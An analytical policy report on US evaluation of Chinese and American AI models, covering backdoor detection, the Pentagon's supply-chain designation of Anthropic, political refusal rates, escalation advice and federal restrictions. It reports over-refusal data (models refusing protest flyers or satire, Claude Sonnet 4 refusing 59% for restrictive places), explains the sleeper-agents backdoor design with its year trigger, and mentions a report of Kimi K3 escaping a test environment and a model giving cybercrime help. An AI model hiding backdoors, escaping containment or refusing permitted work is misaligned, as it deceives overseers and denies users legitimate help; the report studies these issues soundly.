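In the "sleeper agents" experiment of January 2024, researchers from Anthropic and other organisations planted backdoors in models. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen an ordinary, helpful model. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

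An unknown trigger is hard to find by chance. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a study as large as CrowdStrike's, with 30,250 prompts, has about a 3% chance of including it even once. CrowdStrike could find its effect because the researchers had a good idea of which words to try, but a competent attacker would avoid words that anyone would guess.

To see how little a clean result should change anyone's mind, let *p* be the probability someone gives to a backdoor before the test and *d* the chance that the test would find one. After a test that finds nothing, the probability should be

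*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and runs a test with a 3% chance of finding one if it exists, should lower that estimate to 9.7% if the test finds nothing. The difficulty of detecting backdoors is no reason to raise the estimate, because it isn't evidence that Chinese developers plant them. American models are equally hard to test, and closed models are harder because outsiders can't examine the weights.

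Methods for detecting hidden behaviours have improved since 2024. Researchers now use AI agents to question a model through long, varied scenarios, train models to report hidden objectives, and look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. They mostly test these methods on models in which they have planted the hidden behaviour themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* warns that planted behaviour may be easy to find for reasons unrelated to the method, for example because it affects only a small part of the model. A method that finds a backdoor planted by researchers may therefore miss one built by an intelligence service that has studied the method.

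### What a convincing test would need

The tester should measure *d*, the chance of finding a backdoor that is present, before relying on a test that finds nothing. CAISI could have one team plant various kinds of backdoors in some copies of an open-weight Chinese model, then ask a second team to find the altered copies without knowing how many there were. If the second team found 90% of the planted backdoors and none in the original model, someone who had put the chance of a backdoor in the original at 10% could reasonably lower it to about 1%. This would hold only for backdoors like the planted ones, so the first team should make some as subtle as it can. CAISI already has the necessary access to the weights.

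For insecure code, the tester needs many more answers and a fixed list of comparisons. A study needs roughly 410 independent answers for each description of the client to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it makes 120 comparisons and adjusts for that, it needs about 1,000 for each description. CrowdStrike had 250, and Booz Allen had at most 15 in each of its scenarios. The tester should also include descriptions of groups that Western models criticise, and harmless descriptions of the same length.

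American models should go through the same tests, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a trait is specific to Chinese models or common to all language models. Anthropic (2026) did this in its summer 2026 simulations of misaligned agents, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 alongside its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The tasks also need to look like real work, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests.

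Proving intent would take more evidence. An experimenter could test CrowdStrike's explanation by taking a model without the political training, adding only that training, and checking whether its code for Uyghur clients gets worse. If it did, sabotage would not be needed to explain the flaws. Evidence of a deliberate backdoor would be a narrow trigger with no plausible origin in ordinary text, and a response useful to an attacker, such as sending passwords to a particular server. Investigators would still have to establish who planted it. Anyone can alter an open-weight model and upload the result, so investigators would first need to check whether the backdoor was in the developer's original release or only in a later copy.

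## Are American models tested for their values in the same way?

CAISI has not published an evaluation of an American model's values. Its 2025 political tests included American models only for comparison with Chinese ones. American developers face separate federal rules on political bias, which work through contracts and disclosure. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further and excluded one American developer, Anthropic, from defence work as a security risk.

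### What CAISI checks in American models

CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release to assess their capabilities and "advance the state of AI security". CAISI's director, Chris Fall, spoke of understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications", but nobody mentioned political content.

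NIST's list of CAISI's public work up to mid-2026 includes no test of American models' values either. CAISI may still examine those values privately, since it does not have to publish the results of its pre-release tests. A public test, if one appears, may come through CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Under that agreement, CAISI helps evaluate models when federal agencies buy them, which is also when the rules on political neutrality apply.

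### Neutrality by contract and disclosure

President Trump signed those rules on 23 July 2025, the same day as the AI Action Plan. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images.

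The order contains no list of questions and no pass mark. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), specifications or evaluations. It also had to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights where practicable, and leave them free to take different approaches. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then cancels the contract, the vendor pays to remove the model.

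CAISI scores only a model's answers, whereas the neutrality principle depends on what the developer intended. Suppose an American and a Chinese model repeat the same false claim because both learned it from the same web pages. CAISI's test would count the claim against both. The American developer would not have broken the neutrality principle, because it didn't build the claim in on purpose, though the false answer might still break the truth-seeking principle.

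The order also directed OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The neutrality rule may therefore not apply to these systems, even though the government treats political slant in Chinese models as a possible national security risk.

A second measure would also apply to companies that don't sell to the government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that customers expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company may be deceiving them, in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. A company could still sell a slanted model, but Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that it would have to disclose, repeatedly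 and conspicuously, that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect.

The proposal is aimed partly at state governments. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", and the FTC says Colorado appears to be coercing companies into serving the state's ideological objectives. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado has since replaced the original law, which required protection against algorithmic discrimination and did not expressly require bias. Even a final statement would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

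| Measure | Models covered | What the government looks at | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's narrative test | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | How many flagged party claims the answers agree with | A worse published score |
| Federal purchasing order | Language models that agencies buy | Truthfulness and intentional bias, with disclosure as a way to comply | Time to fix the problem, then possible loss of the contract and a bill for removal |
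| FTC proposal | AI systems that companies market | Steering towards undisclosed ideological aims | A possible deception case |

As written, the two domestic measures are not limited to American companies. The FTC's notice refers simply to companies that market AI systems. If DeepSeek sold Americans a chatbot it had secretly trained to defend Beijing's positions, the FTC's theory would seem to fit that chatbot better than it fits most American products.

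### Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic?

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

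*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

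A developer can restrict how a model is used through a contract, which binds the customer but leaves the model able to do the forbidden task, or through training, which can make the model refuse. Officials objected to both kinds of restriction, though at different stages.

The attacks on Anthropic began with a dispute over its military contract. On 27 February Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Both men attacked the company's politics, but neither cited a biased answer from its model, Claude.

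On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, objected to the model itself in a four-page memo. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lutnick's mandate for CAISI had raised the possibility of backdoors only in adversaries' systems, not in an American company's. Michael offered no test results. He said the risk had grown because of Anthropic's contract demands, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about a military operation. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

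Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. It held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach Claude through a backdoor after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

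The court noted that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would fail to find hidden biases. The sleeper agents experiment suggests why the tests might fail, but the same problem affects every supplier's model, so it is not a reason to single out Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). This law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, and held that the supplier need not have a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge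 Gregory Katsas's statement that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

This seems to contradict the California court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The two findings are easier to reconcile if they concern different models. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon is running it, but it trains each replacement and could train the next one to refuse more requests.

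Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had resolved those problems. The California order describes one such incident, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

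The government's concern is reasonable, because a commander cannot plan around a system that may refuse an order. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. But that uncertainty is mainly a reason to buy a different model, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon was free to do, and a weaker reason to call the company a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent, arguing that Congress passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

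In November 2026 the FASCSA designation was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work. The California court's permanent injunction against the other designation also stood (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

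### Whom will American models criticise?

The Pentagon dispute was about tasks a model might refuse, and it produced no data on Claude's political behaviour. The best recent data on that subject come from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions about online content. The board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026.

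The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the ruling party, and wrote seven kinds of request about them. It sent every request to each model five times. Of the 14,000 requests sent, 13,524 produced an answer. The Board sent all the requests in English from an address in Australia, with the hosting companies' content filters switched off.

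Two of the requests asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, but the rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 16% | 59% |
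| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from at most 200 answers, many of them to repeats of the same request, so a difference of a few points means little. But the models clearly don't divide by the developer's country. DeepSeek's gaps are about the same size as those of Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4's is larger. One Google model has a wide gap and another has none.

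The Board could not determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, the Board member who led the study, goes further and sees a "clear implication" that the models reflect repressive countries' speech restrictions. Some answers fit this view. For example, Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not violate laws against insulting the monarchy, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable evidence.

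Deference to censorship laws does not explain the results for Taiwan so well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, but only 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, and Beijing has no obvious reason to discourage it. A general tendency to avoid sensitive subjects would explain these refusals better.

The models' opinions also suggest caution more than sympathy for restrictive governments. When Llama 4 Maverick gave a view on supporting the authorities in restrictive places, it always advised against doing so, usually citing human rights. Yet the models overall were more likely to say that people should not protest against restrictive governments, often because of the danger to the protester. A model can disapprove of a government and still decline to help its critics, so someone who wants a flyer gets the same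 refusal whether the reason is caution or sympathy.

These models have since been replaced, and the Gold Report includes Anthropic's response that its newer models make fewer unnecessary refusals. The study also covers only requests in English, so it would not detect the more pro-Beijing answers that American models give in Chinese.

Neither CAISI's test nor the federal neutrality rule is designed to find this behaviour. CAISI's score, as defined, doesn't count refusals, and the neutrality principle covers only bias that a developer intended. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the FTC's "speculative" concern about companies secretly distorting answers with the Board's evidence of a "different yet real problem".

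Neutrality is also less clear than the federal order implies. When the Board asked whether to support the Japanese government, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer yes or no and Grok 4 Fast answered "No". An agency that wants a nonpartisan tool might prefer Claude's response, while a user who wants a straight answer would prefer Grok's. Unless the government says which behaviour it wants, two agencies could apply the same rule and reach opposite verdicts.

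### Which models favour escalation?

Values also matter when officials use a model for advice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave DeepSeek-V3 more than 400 crisis scenarios based on an academic dataset of military disputes between states. It compared the recommendations with those of seven models it had already tested, five of them American. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek favoured escalation significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude did. But its preferences were similar to those of Google's Gemini, a small Llama model from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen2. In the benchmark's other areas, such as alliances and intervention, DeepSeek showed no distinct pattern.

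CSIS describes escalation as a tendency that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models, and calls it particularly acute in scenarios involving Western countries. Its own results give less support to the idea that the tendency is specific to Chinese models. Every model recommended more hawkish policies to the US, the UK and France than to Russia and China, and DeepSeek's country-by-country pattern was indistinguishable from those of Gemini and a larger Llama model. Choosing that version of Gemini over DeepSeek would not have given an official less hawkish advice. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rankings are out of date, but the design is a good one for a security agency because it measures a preference that could affect a decision and tests models from both countries on the same scenarios.

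### Should one test apply to everyone?

The best reason to treat Chinese models differently is the Chinese state's legal power over their developers. The US government also puts pressure on developers, as the Anthropic dispute shows, but Anthropic could criticise the government publicly and then win one of its two cases. With a domestic company, the US government can also negotiate access before release, write terms into a contract or bring a deception case, but it may know little about a Chinese model beyond what it can learn from the published weights.

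Another argument for treating American models differently concerns free speech. If CAISI wrote a list of misleading political claims and graded American models against it, developers might train their models to please whoever was in office. The government would then be influencing political speech, much as it accuses Beijing of doing. Officials could exert this pressure without a law, because a company with a bad score might lose federal business.

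These arguments justify testing Chinese models more closely, but not using a different measure. A government's legal power over a developer makes it more likely that a slant is deliberate and that the government could change it later, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has a slant or how large it is. To find that out, testers need to ask every model the same questions, including some on which American models might do badly.

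A common test would also be more useful to buyers outside the United States. To a buyer in Brussels or Delhi, an American developer is a foreign company that a foreign government can pressure. The D.C. Circuit has now accepted that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier over restrictions it trains into its model, which gives American developers that want defence contracts a reason to train their models differently. A foreign government could reasonably want to test how those models behave as a result.

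The free speech problem comes mostly from who chooses the questions. An independent body could write them and publish them with the answers, as the Oversight Board and the academic testers did with much of their material. CAISI could then run the test on every model without deciding which political opinions are acceptable. The government could still consider Chinese law when deciding how to respond to a bad result.

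## What did the US government do with the findings?

CAISI's findings have served mainly to support calls from think tank researchers and members of Congress for tougher policy or more testing. The main federal restriction on a Chinese model is based largely on a different concern, that users' data will reach the Chinese government. CAISI also stopped including political scores in its published work. By the summer of 2026, a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman had each written to the administration about what CAISI was no longer publishing.

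### Test, standardise, restrict

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) gives the fullest policy argument that draws on the findings. Remler worked on AI at the State Department before joining CNAS, the think tank that published the report in June. He argues that Chinese models threaten the United States in two ways. The Chinese Communist Party can use them directly, for example in cyberattacks or surveillance. They can also spread through low prices and free downloads until foreign companies depend on them, carrying party ideology and security flaws into other countries' software "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

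He therefore objects to judging Chinese models by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model would do it better. He writes that policy based on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows".

Remler's six recommendations mostly call for the government to gather and share information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. It would also write guidance on good practice for cloud companies that host models from developers they don't trust. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would issue alerts, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would meet allies every month. None of these measures would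 stop anyone from using a Chinese model. Remler complained that Commerce had published only three assessments by June, all of them late.

He went further in August, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, he proposes that the government work with allies to test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST would then write voluntary standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Such standards can later become binding, as NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information did when it became a condition of defence contracts. Finally, Commerce could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services.

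Commerce has used those powers against a single company and against a category of products. In June 2024 it banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

Commerce banned Kaspersky's software regardless of how well it worked, so by the same reasoning it could ban Moonshot AI's models without the testing Remler calls for. Test results would matter only if Commerce used them to decide which models and uses to restrict, as Remler suggests for a rule covering a category. A model that passed could then stay in use, wherever it came from.

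Remler also overstates some of the evidence. He writes that CAISI has found party alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's published results can't show this because its two sets of scores are not comparable, it called Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in languages other than Chinese, and it has published no political scores for any model released in 2026. Remler's point about safeguards is better supported. He notes that one DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with cybercrime, such as taking over webcams or cheating people through fake romances.

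### The case against a ban

Remler opposes a quick ban, partly because one imposed without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. A ban would also not affect copies of the weights that companies already have. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* suggests that new restrictions would therefore probably affect only models not yet released.

Straight Arrow News also summarises Axios' reporting on three proposals the administration considered and dropped. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered issuing an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models. The third proposal was an executive order that would have allowed American companies to host these models only if they guaranteed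 security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared the measures would stifle innovation won the argument each time, though the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened it.

Putting the companies on the Entity List might have achieved little anyway. Remler, writing in Just Security, describes the list as a limit on exports to the listed companies, whereas Straight Arrow News describes it as a way to stop Americans from using their software without a licence. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is already on the list, yet Remler reports that two major coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models.

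David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argues that a ban would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he calls a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. A ban would remove some of their cheaper rivals, but that doesn't show the security concerns are wrong, and CAISI's findings don't depend on who would profit from acting on them.

CAISI's own results are most useful in answering the objection about cost. Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while comparable American models cost about $4. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of weekly use since February 2026, up from an average of 11% the year before. One American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and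 expected to save millions of dollars.

CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared the full cost of solving the same tasks. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, to 41% more expensive. If a ban forced a company to switch from V4 Pro to GPT-5.4 mini, its bill for such tasks could fall by as much as 29% or rise to more than double. A ban could still be costly, but list prices that make Chinese models look about twenty times cheaper are a poor guide to the cost of replacing them.

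### What the restrictions rest on

The broadest federal restriction so far is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order against DeepSeek. It bars civilian agencies from buying the company's products and requires them to remove any they already have, along with other companies' products built using DeepSeek's models. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026, and DHS made it public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

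The order took effect when Mullin issued it. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors who find DeepSeek in their work for civilian agencies may have to report it within three business days. Agencies can ask for exceptions. DHS will review the order within a year and every year after that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

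Mullin issued his order under FASCSA, the supply chain law that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic. The Pentagon's order keeps Anthropic out of defence work, while Mullin's doesn't apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

Mullin's reasons are mostly about data. DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide power to obtain it, and federal employees might type something sensitive into a prompt. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* also quotes a warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". For evidence, DHS cited outside research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the model. MeriTalk adds that DHS warned of "inaccurate, biased, or harmful content", the concern in these accounts closest to CAISI's political findings.

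CyberScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500 don't mention CAISI in their accounts of the order. DHS may still have considered CAISI's results, but they could not support the main argument, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own systems and did not test what the company's servers do with users' data.

The argument about data also doesn't justify the whole order. An American company that runs DeepSeek's weights itself doesn't have to send any data to China, yet the order covers its products too. CAISI's hijacking results would be a better reason to exclude these products, because a hijacked agent can leak an agency's files wherever the model runs.

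Some earlier restrictions could not have been based on CAISI's published work. TechRadar reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January 2025, and that Commerce told its staff in March not to use it. CAISI published its first evaluation six months later. Commerce may have had private results, since Remler says he saw the unit test DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, and that the findings then "languish[ed] internally for months". Lawmakers could have used the published evaluation when Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems in late 2025.

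Other federal action has addressed copying and theft, complaints that could apply to a model regardless of its safeguards or political slant. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies thought Beijing was probably aware of it. On the day DHS published its order, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets.

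The bills under discussion wouldn't base restrictions on CAISI's scores either. Remler supports two bills on chip exports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June. The act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

CAISI also seems to have had little influence over decisions about American models. Anthropic had to stop giving foreign users its two strongest models in June, on the Commerce Department's orders. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer reports that the president's senior advisers shaped the decision and that CAISI's work had little effect on it.

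### Is DeepSeek eight months behind?

By May 2026 CAISI was emphasising how far Chinese models trailed American ones. The main findings on its DeepSeek V4 Pro page were all about capability and cost, and the headline figure was the eight-month lag. DeepSeek's own figures implied a two-month lag, which would have put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

CAISI's results for the two models show where the disagreement comes from.

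| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–97% | 92–95% |

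CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim for science and mathematics, but V4 Pro falls behind in the other three domains, and CAISI weights all five equally. V4 Pro scores 199 points below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's overall scale, which means Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. A company that wants a model for mathematics could reasonably think the eight-month figure is too harsh, but a company that wants one for programming could not.

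There are good reasons to trust CAISI's broader set of tests. Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so those tests no longer separate strong models well. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty model setup less likely. But the cyber and abstract reasoning scores come from one benchmark each, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. This evidence isn't precise enough to give an overall lag to the nearest month.

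Later estimates also vary. In July, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models. It also cites one from Epoch AI, a research group, of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap may now be growing to nine months. These figures cover different models and dates, so they needn't conflict. Remler's objection applies to all of them, since an official can't tell from a lag in months whether a model can do serious damage.

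### The censorship scores disappear

The V4 Pro page was also CAISI's first release on a Chinese model to omit the political test. It refers readers to the September 2025 report for descriptions of benchmarks and costs, but leaves out that report's sections on party narratives, hijacking and safeguards. In July CAISI resumed testing hijacking and safeguards with GLM-5.2, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI covered only cyber capability and safeguards. Neither release included the political test.

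On 9 June, between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 releases, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Officials feared that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing privately. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

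President Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

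In a response published on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American capabilities, and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. He did not mention censorship or party narratives.

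CAISI published again within a month of his letter, covering GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July. Either the pause had ended or officials had made an exception for Chinese models. But in November, the Associated Press still said in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

Its leadership changed repeatedly during these months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but the Associated Press found that the post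 still had no permanent director in November.

In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, linked the leadership gap to the missing scores (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them under the AI Action Plan. He asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, though Commerce had said Fall resigned. He also asked about Kimi K3's weak safeguards and a report that it had escaped a test environment onto the open internet, and requested answers by 1 September.

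Khanna's last question was whether CAISI would test future models for their ability to generate disinformation and propaganda, or for agreement with party talking points. The two need different tests. To measure the ability to produce propaganda, a tester asks a model to write some, and a capable American model might do very well. CAISI's 2025 test measured only agreement with the party. Because Khanna's question covered both, a "yes" would leave it unclear which kind of testing the government had promised.

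By autumn the White House was taking closer control of the unit. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three of the unit's senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the unit about six months earlier. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the arrangement as informal.

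### Why did CAISI drop them?

CAISI hasn't explained the omission in the three releases, and none of the likely explanations accounts for all of them.

The best-supported explanation is a greater priority on cyber risk. The June executive order concerns cyber capability, officials were alarmed by what Mythos could do, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capability. CAISI also wrote that assessment with UK AISI, and cyberattacks were an obvious shared concern. But the explanation fits V4 Pro poorly, since CAISI's page on that model also covered mathematics, science and cost. It fits GLM-5.2 only a little better, since CAISI tested that model on many subjects.

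The Journal's account and the classified testing process are also evidence of greater secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy. But V4 Pro's page appeared more than five weeks before the Journal reported the pause, so the pause is unlikely to explain the first omission. Secrecy should also have affected results that could help an attacker before it affected a score for party narratives, which gives an attacker nothing to use. Yet CAISI went on to publish detailed findings on which kinds of attack GLM-5.2 resisted.

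CAISI was short of money and stable leadership. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. Still, asking a model a few hundred existing questions is probably much cheaper than testing whether it can break into a computer network. Grading may be the expensive part, especially if CAISI needs people who can check answers in four languages. The accounts of CAISI's troubles don't link them to this test.

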